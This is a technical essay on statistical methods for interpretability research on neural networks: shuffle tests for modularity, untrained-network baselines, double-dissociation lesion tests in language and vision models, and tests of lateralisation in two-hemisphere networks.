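In the fully connected network with dropout and pruning, about 70% of a cluster's link strength crosses its boundary, compared with 77% after shuffling. This difference is consistent across training runs, but the clusters are far from isolated. The small convolutional network shows no such difference, and the VGG network shows it only after pruning, which practitioners don't usually apply.

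With an L1 penalty the result reverses, and shuffling makes the network much easier to divide. The n-cut can be very low just because a few neurons are nearly disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues found trained networks like this when they used a related penalty, and retrained them until the problem disappeared. Shuffling may isolate neurons in the same way when most weights are tiny. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about modular organisation.

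Filan and colleagues compared one trained copy of each of six larger ImageNet classifiers with 100 shuffles. All six were significantly easier to divide than their shuffles, but the differences were often small. ResNet-34's n-cut was 6.318, against 6.375 ± 0.001 for its shuffles. This difference is less than 1%, but it amounts to more than 50 standard deviations because the shuffled versions had almost identical n-cuts. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut, 2.906, but its shuffles averaged 2.938, so nearly all of its divisibility remains after shuffling. The researchers attribute this divisibility to the modular architecture that Inception-V3's designers built in.

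The result of a shuffle test can depend on the number of clusters. Filan and colleagues trained 40 fully connected networks and compared each with 320 shuffles. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, the trained network had the lower n-cut in 116 of 120 comparisons. With two clusters, it did so in none of the 40. Their networks divide into several groups more readily than chance predicts, but show no sign of two natural halves.

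A full shuffle destroys both the pattern of connections that survive pruning and the arrangement of their strengths. Filan and colleagues also tried shuffling only the non-zero weights, which keeps the surviving connections in place. In the examples they plotted, the trained networks were easier to divide than these partly shuffled ones, which suggests that the arrangement of strengths matters. The partly shuffled networks were in turn easier to divide than fully shuffled ones, which suggests that the pattern of connections matters too. However, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reported the opposite result for connections in MNIST networks trained without dropout, which were on average harder to divide than random ones. The evidence that strengths contribute therefore looks more secure than the evidence that connections do.

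Clusterability depends on learning, but what the network learns need not be meaningful. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. After pruning, none of ten networks was easier to divide than all its shuffles. With only 3,000 random images, networks without dropout memorised every label, and all ten passed the same test. Their n-cuts averaged 8.746, slightly below the 8.880 of networks trained on real digits. Random labels have no meaningful sub-tasks, so a significant shuffle test can't by itself show that clusters correspond to meaningful sub-tasks.

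Two experiments gave mixed support for the idea that clusters form when parts of a task are separate. In one, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. Pruned networks had n-cuts 0.72 below those of their shuffles, compared with 0.11 when both digits were always the same and the network only had to name the digit. In the other, Filan and colleagues trained networks on a mix of digits and pictures of vertical lines. They expected these networks to develop separate parts for the two kinds of image and so to have lower n-cuts than networks trained on either kind alone, but the n-cuts fell between those of the digit-only and line-only networks.

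### Lobes among the features of a language model

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) looked for regions made of sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. The paper tested whether features that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions, using about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model.

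They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. For every pair of features they calculated the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁•m₀•m•₁m•₀).

Here m₁₁ counts the blocks in which both features are active, m₀₀ those in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ those in which only one is. A dot means summing over both possibilities for that feature. Spectral clustering on these correlations divided the features into "lobes" without using their directions. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. Adding a third lobe roughly separated the English texts into short messages and dialogue versus scientific papers.

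Li and colleagues then clustered the same features using only the angles between them. To measure how well the two divisions agreed, they used adjusted mutual information, which is about zero for chance agreement. They shuffled the angle-based cluster labels among the features to obtain a reference distribution, and the real agreement was 954 standard deviations above its average. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and it beat classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

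These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the lobes match the geometry, because shuffled results vary very little when there are so many features. Suppose 16,000 features divide into two equal lobes and two equal angle-based clusters. If 64% of features fall in matching halves, rather than the 50% expected by chance, the mutual information is about 900 standard deviations above the shuffled average. A result of 954 is therefore compatible with a modest relationship.

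Using the normal distribution to turn such a figure into a p-value would also be unwise. Inception-V3's n-cut was more than four standard deviations below its shuffled average. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one shuffle in 30,000 would be that low, but the p-value of 0.02 means that one of the 100 shuffles was at least as low as the actual n-cut.

Both of Li and colleagues' comparisons keep the trained language model and the record of which features occur together. They therefore support a link between co-occurrence and direction, but do not show whether the model learned it. The link could arise without training, because code contains different tokens from English and even untrained layers would turn different tokens into different activations. Repeating the analysis on sparse-autoencoder features from an untrained model would test this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*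 cites work that found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers, so the concern is realistic.

A lobe's features are directions that can each involve many neurons, so a lobe isn't a region of the network in the usual sense either. Lesioning one would mean removing those directions from the activations. Li and colleagues did not test whether any behaviour depends on a lobe.

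### Shuffled labels, untrained networks and a dead salmon

Shuffling the input labels leaves the network and its activations unchanged. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on three positive film reviews and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on three negative ones. There are 20 ways to choose which three reviews to call positive, and only the real labels give a difference in averages this large, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. With more reviews, the p-value could be tiny even if the network had learned nothing about sentiment, because positive and negative reviews use different words, and a network with random weights also responds differently to different words.

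*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem using BERT, a 2018 language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. The untrained network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

The title refers to a brain imaging experiment that Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) first presented as a poster. The full paper, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, describes putting a dead salmon in a scanner, showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asking it which emotion each person was feeling. The researchers compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest at every voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume. At an uncorrected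 threshold of p < 0.001, a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column appeared active.

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so that threshold would produce around 130 false positives even if there were no real activity. No active voxels remained in the salmon after either of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

Correcting for multiple comparisons would probably also remove the weak correlations in random BERT. It's harder to deal with a probe that does far better than guessing but no better than it would on an untrained network. The correction doesn't help there, because the relationship between activations and labels is real and only the explanation for it is wrong.

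*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a Monte Carlo test, which builds its reference distribution from random draws. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and records a score T, such as a probe's accuracy, then randomises the network B times and repeats the analysis from the start on each version, including fitting a new probe. The p-value again depends on how many of the B scores are at least as high as T. The paper tried this with 100 randomised networks on three probing tasks.

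| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Large effects in every layer | No layer is significant |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Highest accuracy in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significant, with much smaller effects |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Large effect even in the embeddings | The final layers are significant |

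A shuffle of the sentiment labels would probably have given a small p-value for every layer of BERT, since the probes did much better than guessing. Probes also succeeded on the untrained networks, so this success doesn't require training. BERT's layers do carry information about sentiment, but the comparison with untrained networks failed to show that training made this information easier to read off. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger experiment might detect an effect of training.

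For place names, the randomisation replaced only the weights of Pythia's transformer blocks and kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token on entry. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while trained blocks raised it slightly. The trained final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones, which supports the claim that the trained blocks add to what the embeddings provide. Randomising the embeddings as well would have wrongly attributed their information to the blocks.

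Randomising a network takes much less compute than training one, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options that need at most a single run of the model. A researcher can reinitialise one block and leave the others trained, which tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels or the inputs also takes little compute, because the activations can often be reused. Where checkpoints from part-way through training exist, a researcher can use them to test whether a finding appears only after the network has acquired the behaviour.

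Randomly rotating a layer's activations also takes little compute. It is a suitable null for the claim that single neurons, as opposed to arbitrary directions, correspond to a property such as sentiment, because it mixes the contributions of individual neurons. Rotation preserves every distance and angle, so an ordinary linear probe can be used to recover the same information as before, and comparing its accuracy before and after would test nothing.

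Untrained networks are also a poor comparison for most lesion effects. An untrained network performs at chance, so lesioning any part of it barely changes its score. Lesioning almost any useful region of a trained network lowers the score more, so the p-value will be as small as B allows even if the region is ordinary. To test whether a behaviour depends on region A in particular, a researcher should keep the trained network and randomise the choice of region.

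## Showing that one region serves one behaviour and another region a different one

A region that is unusually important for one behaviour may be just as important for others. This remained unclear for Huang's copying heads in GPT-2 small, because the comparison with arithmetic prompts was inconclusive. To claim that region A serves behaviour X in particular, a researcher has to measure how lesioning A affects a second behaviour, Y, and usually has to lesion a second region as well.

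### Why one lesion is not enough

Suppose that lesioning region A lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on behaviour X and by 5 on behaviour Y. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It does not establish that A serves X and has little to do with Y, because X may be easier to disrupt. For example, suppose the lesion damages an operation that both behaviours use, lowering its success rate from 99% to 94%. If Y uses the operation once, its accuracy falls by 5 points. If X uses it eight times and needs every use to succeed, its accuracy falls from 0.99⁸ to 0.94⁸, or from 92% to 61%, a loss of 31 points.

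Matched random regions provide a partial check. If lesioning them lowers scores by 28 points on X and 4 on Y, then A's pattern is ordinary. A second region with the opposite pattern is more convincing, for example if lesioning region B lowers scores by 8 points on X and 28 on Y.

| Region lesioned | Loss on X | Loss on Y | Loss on X minus loss on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| B | 8 | 28 | −20 |

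In a double dissociation, lesioning region A impairs behaviour X more than behaviour Y, and lesioning region B impairs Y more than X. A difference in fragility alone can't explain this result, because X would have to be more fragile than Y under one lesion and less fragile under the other.

### Testing the interaction

Statisticians call this kind of pattern an interaction, because the difference between the two lesions depends on the behaviour. A single number, the contrast, measures it:

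(30 − 5) − (8 − 28) = 45.

If any lesion costs an extra 10 points on X, both brackets grow by 10 and the contrast stays the same.

To get a p-value, the researcher pools the units of A and B, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, lesions each group in turn, and recalculates the contrast. The null hypothesis is that a unit's membership of A or B is unrelated to which behaviour it supports. If k of 999 reshuffles give a contrast of 45 or more, p = (k + 1)/1000. A researcher who didn't predict the direction should also count contrasts of −45 or less. Each reshuffle requires testing both behaviours under each of two lesions, so the test needs about 4,000 evaluations.

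As a small example of the permutation test, take two regions with three heads each, and assume that the effects of lesioning several heads add up. Each head's loss on X minus its loss on Y is 10, 9 and 6 in region A and −8, −7 and −5 in region B. The contrast is region A's total minus region B's, or 25 − (−20) = 45. There are 20 ways to divide six heads into two labelled groups of three, and only the real division gives a contrast that large, so p = 1/20 = 0.05, or 0.1 counting both directions. In a real network the effects seldom add up, particularly where one head can compensate for the loss of another, so the researcher has to lesion every new group instead of summing the effects of single heads.

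The reshuffle should keep fixed how many units each layer contributes to A and to B, for the same reason that random regions should come from the same layers as the region under test. Such a reshuffle is impossible if A lies entirely in layer 3 and B entirely in layer 10. A reshuffle across layers would then show that A and B differ, but the difference might be between the layers in general rather than between these particular units.

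Reshuffling units also keeps the prompts fixed. To generalise to other prompts, the researcher can rewrite the contrast as (30 − 8) − (5 − 28), so that each difference compares the two lesions on the same prompts. The researcher can then randomly swap the labels "A lesioned" and "B lesioned" within each prompt.

A large contrast isn't always a double dissociation. If lesioning A lowers the score on X by 50 points and on Y by 5, while lesioning B lowers both by 10, the contrast is (50 − 5) − (10 − 10) = 45, even though lesioning B affects both behaviours equally. The researcher therefore also has to test separately whether lesioning A impairs X more than Y and whether lesioning B impairs Y more than X. Since both results have to be significant, the pair of tests needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

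### One significant effect and one that is not

A common shortcut is to test each lesion effect by itself and call the two different if only one is significant. Suppose that lesioning A lowers the score on X by 10 points and on Y by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The effect on X is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.012) and the effect on Y is 1.5 (p = 0.13). A researcher might report that A is involved in X but not in Y.

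The difference between the effects is 4 points. With separate prompts for the two behaviours, its standard error is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7, so p = 0.48, and the data provide almost no evidence that the effects differ. If the true effects are equal and each test has a 50% chance of detecting its effect, exactly one of the two will be significant half the time, and the shortcut will lead to a false conclusion each time this happens.

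Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, looked for this error in 513 articles from five leading journals. The error was possible in 157 of the articles and occurred in 79.

The same reasoning applies to two regions and one behaviour. If testing each region against its matched random regions gives p = 0.01 for A and p = 0.2 for B, that doesn't show that behaviour X depends more on A than on B. The researcher has to compare A's 30-point loss directly with B's 8-point loss.

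### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

An interaction on one scale can disappear on another. Suppose the network's accuracy is 50% on X and 99.3% on Y. On the log-odds scale, which is ln[p/(1 − p)] for an accuracy of p, these are 0 and 5. Lesioning A lowers the log-odds by 3 on both behaviours, and lesioning B lowers them by 1 on both. Lesioning A does more damage, but the contrast is zero. In percentage points, lesioning A lowers accuracy by 45.3 on X and 11.2 on Y, while lesioning B lowers it by 23.1 and 1.1. The contrast is now 12 points, because Y starts near its ceiling, where a large change in log-odds makes little difference to accuracy.

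A floor on accuracy can hide an interaction between region and behaviour. On questions with four possible answers, guessing gives 25%, so a network that starts at 80% can lose about 55 points at most. If lesioning region A and lesioning region B both reduce accuracy on behaviour X to the level of guessing, the lesions will appear equally harmful, even if lesioning A lowered the logit difference by 9 and lesioning B by 4.

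It helps to choose behaviours on which the intact network performs about equally well, without being close to floor or ceiling, and to report the contrast on more than one scale. If the network in the original example starts at 90% on both behaviours, the four losses of 30, 5, 8 and 28 percentage points become 1.79, 0.46, 0.68 and 1.71 in log-odds. The contrast is then 2.36, and both halves of the dissociation still hold.

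The safest evidence that region A serves behaviour X and region B serves behaviour Y is that lesioning A impairs X more than lesioning B does, and lesioning B impairs Y more than lesioning A does. For example, a network might score 60% on X and 85% on Y with A lesioned, but 82% on X and 62% on Y with B lesioned. Each comparison is between scores on the same behaviour, so no change of scale that keeps those scores in the same order can reverse it. Such a change could reverse a comparison between a 30-point drop on X and a 5-point drop on Y, since a point on one behaviour may not represent the same amount of impairment as a point on the other.

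### Double dissociations without modules

For much of the twentieth century, neuropsychologists took a double dissociation between two tasks as strong evidence that the mind has a separate module for each. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, gave a counterexample using an artificial network that reads words aloud via their meanings. Some simulated lesions mainly impaired abstract words and others mainly impaired concrete ones, yet the network had no module for either.

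*Commentary on Thomas* attributes the result to the network representing concrete words with more semantic features than abstract words. Concrete words therefore made better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back to refine the meaning, and depended less on the feed-forward connections from spelling to meaning. As a result, lesioning the feed-forward connections produced a relative deficit for abstract words, and lesioning the recurrent connections produced one for concrete words. Both sets of connections took part in reading both kinds of word.

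A significant interaction in Plaut's network would correctly show that lesions to the two sets of connections have different effects, because the sets do contribute differently. But it would be a mistake to call either set the abstract-word region. Similarly, the contrast of 45 supports the claim that X depends more on A, and Y more on B, but it does not show whether A computes anything specific to X.

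Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, raise a different objection. They lesioned a network with a single mechanism and found apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose the amount by which a random lesion hurts X more than Y averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 such lesions, the largest and smallest differences would typically be about +32 and −32, a contrast of around 65. Chance alone would then typically produce a larger contrast than the 45 in the example.

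Researchers can answer this objection with the reshuffling test if they named A and B in advance. For two lesions drawn at random from the same bell curve, the contrast has a standard deviation of about 14, so a contrast of 45 would be rare (p ≈ 0.0007). If they picked A and B from the extremes, they need to measure both again on new prompts. Even if the difference replicates, it may reflect small, stable variations among units rather than a division of labour. Neuropsychologists who compare two unusual patients have a harder version of this problem because they can't draw a thousand lesions at random.

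Other modellers have defended the method, with one reply being that valid double dissociations don't arise in fully distributed networks, and that Plaut's network had different pathways for the lesions to damage. On this view, his result shows that a dissociation reveals some division of labour, though perhaps not the one a psychologist would have guessed. Chater is more cautious. He argues that double dissociation can't, as a general principle, reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that each inference has to be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. His position seems right for artificial networks too, where researchers can get some of that evidence by patching activations or tracing connections.

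*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* adds that single-lesion experiments can mislead about causes, even when researchers combine two of them into a double dissociation. If region A normally does a job that region B can take over, lesioning A alone will understate A's role. Also testing the network with both regions lesioned would expose the overlap.

### Faces and objects in vision networks

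Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained convolutional networks to recognise faces, objects or both. In the network trained on both, they identified the filters that mattered most for each task and lesioned each set. Lesioning the face filters harmed face recognition more than object recognition, and lesioning the object filters did the reverse. The architecture did not assign filters to tasks, so Dobs and colleagues conclude that training on both had split the network into separate systems. Other visual categories showed this split to varying degrees.

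Choosing which filters to lesion by their importance for each task makes a double dissociation more likely. If filters differ at all in what they contribute to the two tasks, lesioning the top face filters will reduce performance on faces more than lesioning the top object filters does, even on new images. The size of the effect, and how well the network still performs each task after the other task's filters are lesioned, are therefore more informative than the p-value.

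*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) chose units by their responses instead of their lesion effects. It silenced units that respond more to faces than to other images and measured the change in recognition accuracy for many categories. Categories that activated the face units more strongly tended to lose more accuracy (r = −0.61, which accounts for 37% of the variation between categories). Two ways of selecting the face units gave this same correlation, and it was −0.54 when the lesion covered only the most selective 1% of units in each layer. The deficits are partly predictable from the face units' responses, but they don't divide sharply between faces and all other categories.

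### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of pronounceable non-words, each 12 items long, and ranked every unit by how much more strongly it responded to the sentences. A unit is a single output value of a transformer layer, and Llama-3-8B has 131,072 of them. They then silenced the top-ranked units in ten models and compared the damage with that from silencing three random sets of the same size.

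With the top 1% of its units lesioned, Gemma-2B continued "The quick brown fox" with fragments of several words run together. After a random lesion, it still continued the sentence with the fox jumping over a lamb. On three collections of language tests, silencing the top 0.125% of units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, while silencing random units lowered it by 0.1.

These results show that language tasks depend far more on the selected units than on random ones, but not that other abilities survive when the selected units are lesioned. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that such a dissociation isn't evident. A model that can no longer understand its input sentences fails every task posed in words, whereas arithmetic and reasoning often remain largely intact in people with damage to the language areas. The selected units respond less to equations and computer code than to sentences,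 but this doesn't establish that lesioning them would spare other abilities.

They used similar contrasts to look for reasoning units and social-inference units, and the results varied by model. To find reasoning units, they compared hard with easy arithmetic problems, then tested the lesioned models on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions. If the units serve demanding thought, lesioning them should reduce accuracy more on harder questions, as it did in three of the ten models. But models usually do worse on hard questions even without lesions, so with four answers to choose from, their accuracy can fall less before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing. This limit can hide the predicted pattern, so the other seven models are only weak evidence that no such units exist.

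For social inference, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps, and reported specialised units in four models. Their summary chart appears to group the models by whether they showed the effect, then give a significance level for each group. Grouping the models this way makes significance easier to reach in the first group. Finding a significant effect in four models but not in six also doesn't test whether the models differ.

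The later study *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) silenced units selected for mathematics and units selected for social inference, and measured the effect of each on both tasks. It covered 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters and used random units and the least active units as comparisons. Silencing the mathematics units often impaired social inference more than silencing the social inference units did, and silencing the least active units sometimes did more harm than either. A double dissociation requires the opposite result, so selecting units by their responses doesn't reliably find those that a task depends on.

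The evidence is stronger for finer distinctions within language. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2024) tested models on judging sentences from two kinds of grammar with identical vocabularies. One had the nested structure of natural languages, and the other depended only on word order. Attribution patching identified different components for the two grammars, and ablating either set selectively lowered accuracy on its own grammar. Because both tasks use the same format and words, a general failure to process the prompt can't easily explain the pattern.

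### Two kinds of aphasia

People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with little grammar but understand relatively well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to produce each aphasia separately in OLMo, an ordinary dense transformer, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts version. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them.

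Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each model on 313 speech samples from people with Broca's aphasia or 63 from people with Wernicke's. They ranked experts (in OLMoE) or feed-forward neurons (in OLMo) by how much they contributed to that training. They then scrambled the weights of the top 0.5% to 2% of these components in the original models. Each lesioned model received an overall score out of 100 on a text version of a clinical test. Intact models scored about 94, and scores below 93.8 count as aphasia.

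In both models, targeted lesions did more damage than random lesions of equal size. In the dense model, scores after Broca and Wernicke lesions soon converged at similarly low levels. In the mixture-of-experts model, scores fell faster after Wernicke lesions than after Broca lesions, with the widest gap at around 2%. Wang and colleagues infer that the dense model's computations for the two syndromes overlap and that experts keep them more separate.

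The overall score can't show that two regions serve different behaviours. In the worked example, damaging region A lowers the two behaviour scores by 30 and 5 points, and damaging region B lowers them by 8 and 28. The average losses are 17.5 and 18, so this double dissociation would look like convergence on an overall score. Conversely, two lesions that damage exactly the same abilities will produce different overall scores if one is more severe. The clinical test has four parts, which cover spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. An interaction test could use the comprehension and speech scores separately to check whether the Wernicke lesion hurts comprehension more than the Broca lesion does, and whether the reverse holds for speech.

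Comparing the architectures also requires testing whether the gap between the two lesions is larger in one model than in the other. Wang and colleagues report no such test, and with only one model of each kind, it would provide little evidence about architectures in general. The lesions remove units of different sizes, about 20 whole networks in OLMoE (two per cent of its experts) but scattered single neurons in OLMo. The sample replies in the paper suggest different deficits. For example, the Broca lesion shortened OLMoE's answer to "How are you today?" to "Yes". But these are replies to one question, and the same lesion made OLMo, the dense model, repetitive instead.

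*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested more directly whether the two syndromes have separate regions by searching 11 models for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a classifier label the model's story or instructions as Broca-like or Wernicke-like. The search found both sets for the same model and prompt in 13 cases, where the two sets shared a median of 54% of the smaller set's heads. The 517 shared heads were three times as many as expected by chance, and the overlap was significant in 11 of the 13 cases.

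The type of damage didn't carry over to new prompts either. The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced 184 answers on other prompts, and only one was of the intended type, although the lesions still damaged language in general. The search had stopped when a single answer crossed the classifier's threshold, so the heads it found were specific to that answer. None of the models used a mixture of experts, so the study supports overlap in other designs but doesn't test Wang and colleagues' result for OLMoE.

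Adding a direction to the activations worked better than removing heads. The direction was the average difference between the model's activations on patients' transcripts and its activations on healthy speakers' transcripts. Two experts then labelled answers to new prompts, and a type counted if either expert chose it.

| Direction added | Judged Broca-like | Judged Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Broca | 44 of 76 (58%) | 9 of 76 (12%) |
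| Wernicke | 13 of 77 (17%) | 44 of 77 (57%) |

The contrast is 86 points, and the pattern crosses over as a double dissociation requires. The 153 answers come from only seven models, so they are not all independent observations. Because each direction spreads across a whole layer, the result distinguishes two patterns of activity but does not show that they belong to different regions.

### Shared and language-specific parameters

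Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, looked for separate regions for English, Chinese and French in six models. They fine-tuned each model on novels in each language and scored every parameter by its size times the total size of its gradients. They defined a shared core as the 1% of parameters with the highest scores summed over the three languages. For each language, they defined a specific region as the 1% of parameters whose rank in that language most exceeded their rank in the other two.

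Cui and colleagues measured an unusual behaviour, which is how well a model's activations predict human brain activity. The brain data came from scans of 112 people, each listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Cui and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts this activity from the model's final-layer activations on the same text, and scored it by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. A lesion effect is therefore a drop in this correlation, which isn't the same as a loss of skill in the language.

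Zeroing the core lowered the correlation by an average of 60.32% and severely damaged the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, worse than choosing tokens at random. Zeroing a language-specific region did much less harm and affected the correlation most for listeners who spoke that language. Between English and French, zeroing one language's region affected the correlation more for speakers of the other than for Chinese listeners.

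The comparison between core and specific lesions is hard to interpret because the core lesion did much more overall damage to the model. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying the size of the lesions and matching them on the general damage they cause. Their random lesions make it unlikely that zeroing an arbitrary 1% of parameters would have had the same effect, but a broken model will predict brain activity poorly whatever the shared core contributes.

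The matching between lesions and listeners resembles a double dissociation, but the analysis does not test the interaction between lesion and language. Cui and colleagues tested each lesion against the intact model at every point in the brain, then compared the resulting maps of t-values. A t-value depends on the number of people as well as the size of the loss, so the same loss with the same spread would give a t-value about a third larger in the 49 English listeners than in the 28 French ones. Cui and colleagues rescaled the maps before combining them into an index of language specificity, but they did not report a p-value for the difference between languages.

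Their data would allow a direct test. For each listener, the researcher subtracts the loss caused by the Chinese-specific lesion from the loss caused by the English-specific lesion. The researcher then averages this difference within each group and subtracts the average for the 35 Chinese listeners from the average for the 49 English listeners. Shuffling the language labels among the 84 people gives the reference distribution for this contrast. The English and Chinese listeners suit this test because they were scanned with the same type of scanner, whereas the French listeners were scanned with another. The two groups would still differ in the recording and translation of the book they heard, as well as in language.

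## Testing whether a behaviour is lateralised in a two-hemisphere network

A behaviour is lateralised if it depends more on one half of a network than on the other. A claim of lateralisation can concern a single behaviour, whereas a double dissociation involves two. It applies only to networks with two halves to compare, which few designs have.

### Which networks have hemispheres

A network has hemispheres if it contains two parallel halves that exchange little or no information before a later layer joins them. Many such networks are small models of the brain. For example, Chang and Lambon Ralph's model in *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants* reproduces the finding that damage on the left impairs speech but damage on the right may not. Machine-learning researchers have also built two-sided versions of image classifiers and motor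 controllers. Other designs divide only one component. *A consequence of failed sequential learning* (2026) models memory for meanings as two subsystems that learn separately, and compares them to the two sides of a split brain.

An ordinary transformer has no hemispheres. The attention heads and neurons in every layer read from the same residual stream and add to it, so any two halves a researcher marks out exchange information at every layer. Heads are also numbered arbitrarily, so a split between heads 1–6 and heads 7–12 is no more natural than one between odd and even heads.

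A behaviour will depend more on one half of a network than the other even when the halves are arbitrary. Suppose that lesioning six heads one at a time reduces the number of correct answers by 9, 7, 6, 2, 1 and 1, and that these effects are additive. There are ten ways to divide the heads into two groups of three. The most uneven split puts the first three together, for losses of 22 and 4, and would look like strong lateralisation. But the losses differ by 7.2 answers on average across the ten splits, so some imbalance is normal even in a network without hemispheres.

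A researcher who claims that a behaviour is lateralised in a transformer has to justify how they split the network. They should base the split on something other than the lesion effects, such as evidence that few strong connections cross it. The imbalance in lesion effects between the two halves should also be larger than in most random splits of the same sizes. The researcher can test this with the p-value (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random splits and k is the number of those with an imbalance at least as large as the observed one. Natural halves may be hard to find. When Filan and colleagues divided fully connected image classifiers into two clusters, the trained networks were no easier to divide than versions with shuffled weights.

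### The laterality index and the raw difference

Let E_L be the lesion effect of the left hemisphere and E_R that of the right. The laterality index is

LI = (E_L − E_R) / (E_L + E_R).

If lesioning the left hemisphere reduces performance by 30 percentage points and lesioning the right reduces it by 10, the index is 20/40, or 0.5. As long as neither lesion improves performance, the index ranges from −1 (only the right matters) to 1 (only the left matters).

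But lesion effects can be negative, either by chance or because the lesioned hemisphere was interfering with the behaviour. With effects of 1 and −0.9, the index is 1.9/0.1 = 19. With effects of 1 and −1.1, it is 2.1/(−0.1) = −21, which wrongly indicates that the right hemisphere matters more. One such value can distort an average. Nine networks with an index of 0.1 and one with an index of 19 have a mean of about 2, which is outside the index's intended range.

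The index also does not reflect the size of the effects. A network that loses two answers out of 500 after a left lesion and none after a right lesion has an index of 1, the same as a network that loses 300 after a left lesion and none after a right lesion.

The raw difference, D = E_L − E_R, has neither problem. The intact score cancels out, so D is the score with the right hemisphere lesioned minus the score with the left lesioned. Suppose the network answers 70 of 500 prompts correctly only when the lesion is on the right, and 30 only when it is on the left. Then D is 40 prompts, or 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1 to 11.9. Researchers should report D and its interval, and add the index only when both E_L and E_R are clearly above zero.

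### Swapping left and right across training runs

That interval describes one trained network and would hold for other prompts of the same kind. It doesn't show that another network with the same architecture would favour the left hemisphere. To make a claim about the architecture, the researcher has to train several networks, each from its own random starting weights, and treat each network as one observation. Checkpoints from a single run don't count as separate networks, and neither do fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model.

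If the architecture and training favour neither side, the labels "left" and "right" are interchangeable within each network. Swapping them reverses the sign of D, so the sign-flip test applies. Each network has one sign, so n networks have 2ⁿ equally likely sign patterns.

Suppose six networks have differences of 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2 points. The average is 6.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 10.3 if the differences are roughly normally distributed. Only two of the 64 possible sign patterns, all positive and all negative, give an average that far from zero, so p = 2/64, or 0.031. If the last difference had been −2, four patterns would have given an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, and p would have been 4/64, or 0.0625.

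With n networks, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. Five networks can't reach 0.05, because their minimum is 0.0625. Six can, but only if all six favour the same side, and the minimum for ten is 0.002. Adding prompts makes each D more precise but doesn't lower the minimum. A researcher who predicted the direction before training can use a one-sided test, which halves the minimum and makes five networks enough. That is reasonable when the design favours one side, for instance because only the left hemisphere connects to the output for words.

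### Lateralised in every network, but not in the same direction

In a fully symmetric architecture, the two hemispheres differ only in their random starting weights. If a small early advantage grows during training, the behaviour may settle on the left in about half of the networks and on the right in the others. The average D will then be close to zero even though every network is strongly lateralised. The label-swapping test should not be significant, because its null hypothesis is true by design. A significant result would suggest that the code treats the two sides differently.

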